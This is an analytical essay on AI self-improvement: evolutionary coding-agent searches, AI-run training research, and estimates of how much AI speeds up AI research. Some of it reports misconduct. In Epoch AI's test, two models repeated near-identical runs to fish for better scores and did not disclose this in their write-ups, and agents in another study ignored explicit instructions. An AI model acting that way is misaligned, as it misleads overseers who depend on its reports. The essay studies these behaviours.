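The first experiment used SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. In 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents acquired a tool that could replace a single piece of text instead of a whole file. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

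The Polyglot figures come from the full benchmark, where the best agent's score rose by 16.5 points. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, it rose by 24 points, from 14.0% to 38.0%. The SWE-bench score also comes from tasks that guided the search, so it may be too high.

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
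| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, one bad edit hampers all the later ones, and the search made almost no progress. Always choosing the best agent worked better but still fell well short of the full system. The version that always chooses the best agent imitates the Self-Improving Coding Agent, another 2025 system. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes that system as promoting its best agent to be the next editor.

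The third version is the most relevant to self-improvement because its agents change while the editor stays the same. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. Ordinary search with a fixed editor can therefore account for more than half of the improvement, and letting the editor change added about 10 points on each benchmark. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference on that benchmark.

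### Eighty agents for $22,000

The Darwin Gödel Machine needed only 80 iterations, but one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 for each new agent. By comparison, ShinkaEvolve's 150 circle-packing programs cost about 8 cents each.

Most of the money evidently went on testing. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Just over half of the new agents could still edit code, so about 41 took the 60-task test. Their nearly 2,500 attempts cost about $14,000, not counting the failed agents or the larger test. Sixty Polyglot tasks cost only about $5, because they are simpler and the agents used a smaller model.

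The cost also complicates the comparison with a fixed editor. The fixed-editor version cost only about $10,000 on SWE-bench, probably because just 32.5% of its agents could still edit code, so fewer needed the full test. Both versions ran for 80 iterations, but for the same money as the self-rewriting version, the fixed-editor version could have run for about 175. Its progress had slowed early, so the extra iterations might not have closed the 11-point gap, but part of that gap may have come from testing more working agents in the self-rewriting version.

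### Getting more from each test

The Darwin machine relies on the assumption that an agent that solves more coding tasks will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found only weak support for this. In the Darwin machine's runs, the correlation between an agent's score and the best score among its descendants was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

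The Huxley machine instead judges an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It calculates the share of task attempts across the whole clade that succeeded. Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks but its descendants solved only 8 of 40, giving the clade a success rate of 14 out of 50, or 28%. If agent B solved 4 of 10 and its descendants 26 of 40, its clade's rate is 60%, so B is the more promising parent despite its lower score. Wang and colleagues tested this estimate against the score of an agent's best descendant, leaving out the branch containing that descendant so that its own results wouldn't inflate the correlation. The correlation was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

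The Huxley machine also tests agents one task at a time, so an agent that fails its first few tasks needn't be tested on 50 more. Its rule for adding agents allows about 55 in a run of 800 rollouts, while the Darwin machine could give only 13 agents the full 60-task test with the same number of rollouts.

From the same starting agent and with 800 rollouts each, the Huxley machine reached 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks, and the Darwin machine 53.3%. That is a difference of two tasks. The saving in machine time was much larger:

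| Benchmark | Darwin machine, CPU-hours | Huxley machine, CPU-hours | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1,231 | 517 | 2.4 times |
| Polyglot | 2,385 | 347 | 6.9 times |

The Huxley machine saves time by starting a new job as soon as any processor becomes free. This is not a gain in sample efficiency, because both systems made the same number of rollouts. The hours measure how long a run reserved its processors. The language models run elsewhere, so the hours don't show whether the Huxley machine also saved compute there.

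In a larger run, Wang and colleagues started from a better agent and used 8,000 rollouts, ten times as many as before, on all 500 SWE-bench tasks. The agent's score rose only about 8 points, from 53.2% to 61.4%. It also improved on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, from 34.8% to 40.1%, slightly above a leading human-designed agent with the same model.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets more information from rollouts the search has already run. Earlier systems usually show the editor one failed attempt. The Mendel machine can show it two attempts by the same agent on different tasks, which helps separate a recurring weakness from a chance failure. It can also show attempts by two agents from different lineages on the same task, so that one can learn from the other's success.

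With 200 rollouts and a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, the Mendel machine raised the SWE-bench score from 68.3% to 78.3%, while the Huxley machine reached 73.3%. On Polyglot, the Mendel machine went from 50.8% to 93.2% and the Huxley machine to 77.9%. Both systems used a similar number of tokens per edit. The SWE-bench run took about 96 hours on eight H100 chips, which would cost roughly $1,500 at $2 per chip-hour. Much of the saving relative to the Darwin machine's $22,000 must come from the cheaper model and fewer rollouts, so the difference in cost doesn't show how much the method itself saves.

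The Mendel machine's edits also helped more on new tasks. Liu and colleagues took the scaffolds evolved on Polyglot and tested them on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The Mendel scaffold raised the score from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley scaffold lowered it to 13.3%. However, they could do only a few independent runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Small differences between such systems may be due to chance. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates the gain a search would appear to make if none of its changes had any effect. If it tried 99 useless changes and kept each one that beat the best score so far, it would accept 4.2 of them on average, and its score would appear to rise by 2.5 standard errors. With a standard error of 5 points, that is an apparent gain of 12.5 points. The calculation assumes independent errors, but agents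 tested on the same tasks have related ones, so the result is a reference point rather than an estimate for these systems. Chance could account for a lead of two or three tasks, but hardly for the Mendel machine's 42 points on Polyglot.

### Can the improver itself improve?

The Darwin machine can get better at editing its own code as it improves on its benchmark, because both tasks involve programming. Getting better at reviewing scientific papers doesn't make an agent better at editing code. The machine's diagnosis step is also fixed and uses instructions that people wrote for coding agents.

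In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) remove these limits by combining two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits both the task agent and itself. They ran the system five times on two jobs at once, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. Median accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0 to 71%. The robot score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 from a standard reward. When the original meta agent made all the edits, accuracy was 0 and the robot score was 0.213.

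The starting score of 0 exaggerates the improvement in paper review. The first agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the early progress came from learning the right one. When people adapted the Darwin machine's fixed instructions to the two jobs, it scored 59% and 0.348. The differences from the hyperagents' scores were not statistically significant, but the hyperagents saved people the work of adapting the instructions.

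To test whether the meta agent had improved, Zhang and colleagues moved it to a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They measured

imp@50 = test score of the best task agent found in 50 iterations − score of the starting task agent

The meta agent stayed fixed during these iterations, so the measure compares editors as they were at the start:

| Starting point | imp@50 |
|---|---|
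| Original meta agent and task agent | 0.00 |
| Evolved task agent, original meta agent | 0.10 |
| Original task agent, evolved meta agent | 0.62 |
| Both evolved | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the evolved meta agent. It had added a record of earlier versions' scores, which showed whether changes were helping, and a memory for plans and explanations. In one note, it recorded that an edit had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of papers, and it proposed stricter rules for the next version. Tracking scores and keeping notes are useful for almost any task, which may explain why these habits carried over to mathematics.

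A swap test gives better evidence of recursion than a rising score. Chen and colleagues, who propose the test, explain that the agent and its editor usually change together, so a large late gain may only mean that the current agent is easy to improve. In a swap test, an early editor and a later one improve the same starting agent on the same budget. Only four of the 26 studies that claimed to have produced a better improver made this comparison. The Darwin machine's fixed-editor experiment shows that letting the editor change helped over a whole run, but not that a later editor would do better from the same start. The hyperagent experiment comes much closer to a swap test, because the original and evolved meta agents both worked on the original task agent for 50 iterations.

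But equal iterations may not mean equal resources. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that some candidates take longer to run than others. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that the work of finding the better improver should be counted too. The evolved meta agents came from earlier runs of 100 iterations, which the 50 iterations don't include. Someone who wanted only a mathematics grader could have used those earlier runs to work on mathematics from the start.

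In a longer experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the meta agent keep changing for 200 iterations on mathematics grading. Runs that began with evolved hyperagents reached 0.640, and runs that began with the original agent reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience helped the system improve faster at first but did not clearly raise its final score. Reusing one evolved meta agent for many new jobs could still save resources.

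Full recursive self-improvement needs more than one such step. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts a gain as recursive when the new system can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. To show that improvement is accelerating, later swap tests would have to find advantages that grow over several generations. Zhang and colleagues found an improver that transfers to a new job, but they say they have not established self-accelerating improvement. Their language models stayed frozen, and people fixed the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

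### Why a fixed test sets a ceiling

If two agents solve every task in a test, the test can't show which is better. Even before scores reach 100%, it can't distinguish agents whose scores differ by less than the noise. The Mendel machine's best Polyglot agent solved 93% of its tasks, so further edits could raise its score by at most 7 points. An edit might still improve an ability the test doesn't measure, but the search would favour it only by luck.

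Cambridge doctoral student Alex Iacob argues in the university's *The Red Queen hypothesis* that a test defines what counts as progress, so its quality limits how far an agent can improve. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a system in which the evaluator evolves too. The system divides the search into periods. Within each period, one evaluator stays fixed so that its scores are comparable, while the search develops possible replacements. At the end, a new evaluator takes over only if it does better on a trusted set of examples, such as proofs graded by people. After a replacement, the system deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator and retests agents when the search returns to them.

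Iacob and colleagues had AI agents write scientific papers and other AI agents review them. A reviewer evolved without replacements accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. The researchers then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that their predecessor had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions.

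Writers that evolved alongside the changing reviewers also did better. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of their papers on average, compared with 21.8% for writers evolved with a fixed reviewer. The two searches used about the same number of tokens. The panel was hardly a neutral measure of quality, since one member came from the Red Queen search itself and acceptance rates for the same writer ranged from 2% to 81% depending on the reviewer. The gain appeared with all four reviewers, so the new writers did improve at something that AI reviewers reward, but no people judged the papers.

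The results for mathematical proofs were weaker. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system, with standard errors of about 0.4. Without the Red Queen machine's own grader on the panel, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed system scored 4.08.

Evolving the evaluator can let agents improve further, but the trusted examples used to choose each new evaluator also limit progress. If the examples contain mistakes, or are too easy to distinguish a good evaluator from a better one, they are a poor guide for choosing a replacement. People could add harder examples, but progress would then depend again on a supply of human judgement.

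The team also tried to make the search cheaper. In a paper-reviewing experiment, Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra did much of the work alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to the University of Cambridge, this cut the cost of search tokens by a factor of about 13 and performed nearly as well as GPT-5.5 alone. Nic Lane, who supervises the group, called it "a narrow result". The saving came from using a cheaper model for most of the work, and isn't evidence that the search needed fewer samples.

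### A better scaffold or a better model?

An evolved scaffold is most valuable if it also works with the next model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports what happened when the language model changed and the scaffold stayed the same:

| Benchmark | Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
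| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, used in the search | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The evolved scaffold was even more useful with a newer Claude model on SWE-bench, but on Polyglot it added only about a point with either Claude model. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting scaffold raised the Polyglot score slightly more than the evolutionary run did. The evolved scaffold may have mostly corrected weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

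New models soon overtook the Darwin machine's results. The small Qwen model in the Mendel experiments started at 68.3% on a 60-task SWE-bench subset, well above the 50.0% the Darwin machine had reached the year before. The tests and starting scaffolds may differ somewhat, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole 18-point gap. A developer who had waited for the new model would have had a better agent without paying for the search.

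Waiting for a stronger model doesn't always make the scaffold unimportant, though. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, scored 45.0% on the same SWE-bench subset with the starting scaffold and 75.0% with the scaffold that the Mendel machine had evolved for Qwen.

The Red Queen experiments measure how far a simple scaffold can go with a stronger model. They used GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, at three settings for how much the model reasons. The simple scaffold was mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines:

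| Reasoning effort | Simple scaffold | Evolved with a fixed evaluator | Evolved with changing evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

At low effort, the Red Queen scaffold scored 13 points higher than the simple scaffold and nearly matched the simple scaffold's score at high effort. At high effort, its advantage shrank to less than 3 points, and the scaffold evolved with a fixed evaluator did slightly worse than the simple one. Both scaffolds were evolved at low effort, which may partly explain the pattern. The results suggest that a good scaffold and extra reasoning can partly substitute for each other. A company could therefore save compute if it runs the agent often enough to make up for the compute used in the search, and if the evolved scaffold doesn't make many more model calls per task.

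The agents keep improving for a while, but no run has yet shown that the improvement speeds up, and switching to a new model can improve an agent more than the whole search does. All these systems also leave the most powerful part of the agent, its model's weights, unchanged. Agents could in principle rewrite the scripts that train their own models, and *Darwin Gödel Machine* proposes this as a next step, but its experiments did not include it because training a new model takes so much compute.

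## Can AI find more efficient ways to train AI?

Large models already do some of the research used to build their successors. If that research makes training more efficient, the two routes merge, because systems built by scaling would be finding the efficiency gains. A full training run takes too much compute to repeat for every idea, so researchers usually have an AI system test its ideas on small models, then check whether the best ideas still work on larger models.

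### A loss function written by GPT-4

DiscoPOP, from 2024, is an early example. Its developers wanted a better loss function for preference training, which shows a model two answers to the same prompt and teaches it to favour the one people preferred. GPT-4 wrote a loss function as code, and the developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with it, then gave GPT-4 the resulting score before it wrote the next one. They tested about 100 functions this way.

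The standard method at the time was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Let x measure how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer, starting from x = 0. DPO's loss is log(1 + e^(−x)), which falls as x rises. GPT-4's function mixes it with a second term:

loss = (1 − w) × log(1 + e^(−x)) + w × e^(−x), where w = sigmoid(20x)

The weight w rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 in a narrow band around x = 0. Pairs on which the model has moved the wrong way therefore get roughly the DPO loss, while pairs on which it has moved the right way get an exponential loss, which at x = 1 pushes about 37% harder than DPO. In between, the loss oddly rises from 0.79 at x = −0.12 to 0.88 at x = 0.07, so at the start of training it pushes the model slightly away from the preferred answer. The developers still reported better results than DPO's, including on tasks that the search hadn't used.

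Few people would have added that bump on purpose, but both components were already familiar. The developers compared quality after training, so their results don't show how much data or compute the new loss saves. ShinkaEvolve's balancing loss is a later discovery of the same kind.

### Tuning small training runs

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a short program that lets a coding agent edit the training script of a small language model. In the public version, the agent changes the script, trains the model for five minutes on one graphics processor, and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better. Each training run counts as one sample.

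Karpathy left an agent tuning a 12-layer model for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Some corrected Karpathy's own oversights, such as a missing scaling factor that had left the model's attention too diffuse. The changes also worked on a 24-layer model, which is still very small by commercial standards. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an 11% reduction on code that an expert had already tuned by hand.

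An independent project, *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops*, used the same task to train the agent itself. It used the result of each experiment to update the weights of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, over 495 training steps. Such training is worthwhile only if the agent becomes good enough at choosing experiments to make up for those used to train it.

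People have made much larger savings in the NanoGPT speedrun, the best-known contest for training speed. Entrants train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight H100 chips, and they have cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code for one record and asked them to match the speed of the next. The agents struggled to reproduce the improvements even with detailed hints about what had changed.

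Newer models are better at this kind of work, but the methods they find are still familiar. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested models including Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a task that rewards step-by-step improvement. In earlier experiments, agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly because they focused too much on other people's submissions. This time, the company cut off their internet access. The models differed widely in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how well they interpreted noisy results. But no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques in the winning runs all resembled published ones.

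Adaption's AutoScientist also searches among known options, and its published win rates measure quality, not efficiency. The gain at the largest scale is still AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time, which came from a faster kernel and did not reduce the number of tokens the model needs.

### Can AI invent a training method?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, which asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had published in a recent paper the models had never seen. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), uses a model as its own teacher. The model attempts a task and gets feedback, such as an error message. It then uses the feedback to grade each token of its original attempt. SDPO is therefore a form of on-policy distillation that doesn't need a stronger teacher, and it gets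 more training signal from each rollout than a pass-or-fail score provides.

Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $6,000 at $2 an hour, but no internet access. Each agent had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and analyse the results until it beat a strong existing method or gave up.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied it from earlier methods it had access to. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and excluded improvements that broke the spirit of the task, Sol's share fell to 15%. Owen's full report (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, which the shorter account treats as no improvement.

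Both models also inflated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best, so random variation made a useless method look better. The transcripts show that both recognised this would raise their scores falsely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. The researchers had to check every claim by hand, which offsets some of the time saved by automation.

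Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so their results are weak evidence of whether AI can invent such a method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original paper, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. The difficulty is therefore not only in coming up with the idea, because the models also had trouble making a known idea work.

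The test's baseline is demanding because Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had succeeded, and most ideas human researchers try don't lead to a paper of that quality. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same 3,000 GPU-hours and count how many found something as good. The 15% is also a rough figure because the test used only one target method. But both agents fell so far short that a somewhat easier target would probably not have changed the conclusion.

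Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used expert judgement instead of a score to evaluate agents. In their method, called shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central question of a good unpublished paper, and the paper's own authors grade the result. They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

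The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They also ignored explicit instructions on how long to explore and how often to ask for a review. A second model in a different scaffold failed in the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had already spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them stricter. But earlier models tested in *InnovatorBench* also showed promise on research tasks that were mostly coding and struggled with those that involved algorithms.

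These failures are puzzling given AI's results in mathematics, such as the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which needed new ideas. One likely reason is that a computer can check a proof exactly, whereas a training experiment gives a noisy number after hours of computing. The researcher then has to decide whether a small gain is real and whether a failure comes from the idea or from a bug. Fable 5.1 may have abandoned a working method because it mistook noise or a bug for a flaw in the method.

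### What the laboratories measure

The leading laboratories have far more evidence about AI's part in research, but most of what they publish is about how much AI is used. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had done less total work than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at public prices.

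OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025. The company's computing power had also grown, so agents don't explain all of the increase.

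OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category had grown since January. Code made up the largest share at the start of the year, and technical help and monitoring of training runs had since grown notably. High-level planning still made up a minimal share. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

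OpenAI updated its figures in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models.

Agents can also run a whole stage of training. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly vague prompt. This is an example of one model helping to make another, but an agent can post-train a model with established methods, without inventing new methods. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates both models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

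Anthropic makes a bolder claim about research direction. In June, according to The Decoder, it said Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. OpenAI's figures give a different impression, perhaps because the two companies count different things. A project can involve hundreds of small choices about what to try next and one about whether the project is worth doing, and a percentage of decisions gives them all equal weight.

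### From lines of code to research progress

Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warns that code output is hard to translate into research productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher there, tried to do it anyway, using a standard economic model in which research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does:

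research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

The exponents assume that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The result barely changes if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other, because the eightfold figure would already reflect researchers moving their time to whichever was more useful.

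The weak point is that a line of code may be worth less than before. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. Correcting for that, and for AI helping less with the most important code, reduces the estimated gain to about twofold. Agents also make it easy to write programs that nobody really needs. Kwa's best guess is 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree, according to the analysis.

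Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour, so researchers working 2.8 times as productively would make progress less than 2.8 times as fast. Kwa cites a rough formula in which the overall speed of research grows with labour to the power 0.55, which would make progress 1.8 times as fast. This helps explain why Anthropic reported in April that AI's effect was "well short of" doubling its overall pace. It said the gains were mainly in engineering execution and much less in research judgement.

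Staff surveys are hardly more reliable. In one Anthropic survey, 4 of 18 respondents thought that its Mythos Preview model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the scaffold. METR (2026) reviewed a different survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

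The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

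METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for that share of the extra speed, it alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR divided the credit. METR acknowledges that much of this material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. But Anthropic's own estimate was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up at less than double, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version.

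Part of the acceleration may be visible only inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that explanation doesn't fit once unreleased models are included.

If more compute doesn't explain the faster progress, better methods or better data must. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats a model's capabilities as the product of training compute and what Anthropic calls compute multipliers, which are improvements that get more capability from each operation. If the two used to contribute equally, and compute still grows at its old rate, the multipliers must grow three times as fast as before for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra gives a range of about 2.5 to 3 times for this increase in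 the multipliers' growth.

By that reasoning, AI is already helping make training substantially more compute-efficient. The figures don't show whether agents came up with the improvements or implemented human colleagues' ideas faster. They also don't show whether the models now learn from fewer samples.

### Faster execution and new ideas

An AI that speeds up research can improve models without helping them learn from less data. For example, an agent that writes reinforcement-learning tasks ten times as fast gives the laboratory more tasks to train on. Benchmark scores go up, and poor sample efficiency limits progress less. If Patel is right that most recent progress has come from such data, much of the acceleration at Anthropic could be of this kind.

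Tuning can make training more efficient, but the gains are usually small. Cutting training time a thousandfold would take about 60 successive improvements as large as Karpathy's 11%, and the easiest ones usually come first. The largest savings in samples have come from changing how a system learns, as with the 500-fold saving that EfficientZero and BBF made in Atari games. Models need tens of thousands of times more language than people do, and closing that gap will probably take several advances as large as the one in Atari.

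Faster execution could still lead to such ideas. Agents can try many more variations than people can, including ones that look wrong, like the bump in DiscoPOP's loss. They can also quickly build and test their human colleagues' ideas, so a laboratory doesn't need an inventive agent to benefit. Both approaches depend on reliable tests that use little compute. Karpathy's agent could try 700 changes because results on a small model were a good guide to results on a slightly larger one. If small-model results are a poor guide to which ideas work at full size, agents will need large training runs, and the laboratories with the most compute will be able to test the most ideas.

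## Do efficiency gains themselves depend on scale?

AI agents that look for better training methods usually test them on small models. Whether they can find the most valuable methods this way depends on how each method's savings change with model size. Some methods save the same fraction of compute at every size, while others save little on a small model and a great deal on a large one.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

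Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given performance, owing to better methods and data. It is hard to measure because laboratories have been increasing their compute at the same time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate the two using 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla formula, dropped the constant E, which their data couldn't pin down, and let both penalties shrink with the year of publication:

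L = A/N^α × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + B/D^β × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year and Y₀ is a fixed reference year. The fitted values of a and b give how fast loss falls when model size and data stay the same. A newer model then performs like an older one that had more parameters and was trained on more text. If this effective parameter count doubled every 24 months and the effective amount of text doubled every 12, the compute needed for a fixed loss would halve every 8 months, because compute depends on the product of the two and their growth rates add up.

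In the real data, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their results to an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times between 2014 and 2023. Developers' use of compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so scaling contributed more than efficiency did. Ho and colleagues also warn that no comparison in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000 times, and that their method can't separate better algorithms from better data.

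Newer estimates are higher and even less certain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach each level of capability. One way of averaging the trends gives an efficiency gain of 60 times a year, while the median is 16 times. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, estimates the current rate for all training at about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

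Ho also explains why the range is so wide. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair would give an efficiency gain of 244 million times a year. The 2024 formula has a different weakness, because it assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower.

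A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 25 months to match a given model if efficiency triples each year, and 12 months if it grows tenfold each year. By then the leader will have a better model. The calculation assumes that the smaller laboratory gets the same efficiency gain as the leader, which may not be true.

### Why the largest gains appear at large scale

A tenfold efficiency gain every year seems too large to come from the known changes in method. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two have fairly similar designs.

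Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing gains experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and removed its improvements one at a time. Most had saved less than a factor of two in compute. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the leading design before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly.

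All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, made training 7.9 times more efficient at this small scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for sparse models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total to about 76 times, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

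Much of the difference could come from loss curves with different slopes. Subtract the loss that even a perfect model would have, and suppose that the rest falls as C^(−s₁) with an old method and C^(−s₂) with a new one, where C is compute. If the curves cross at C₀, the old method needs

(C/C₀)^(s₂/s₁ − 1)

times as much compute to match the new method's loss at C. Here is an invented example with exponents of 0.08 and 0.10 and curves that cross at 10¹⁴ operations:

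| Compute for the new method | Old method's loss at that compute | New method's loss | Times more compute the old method needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2.77 | 2.52 | 3.2 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.91 | 1.59 | 10 |
| 10²² | 0.92 | 0.63 | 100 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.44 | 0.25 | 1,000 |

The new method is the same in every row of the table, but the compute it saves rises from none to a thousandfold as you read down. Below 10¹⁴ operations it does worse than the old method, so a laboratory that tested it only at that scale would reject it.

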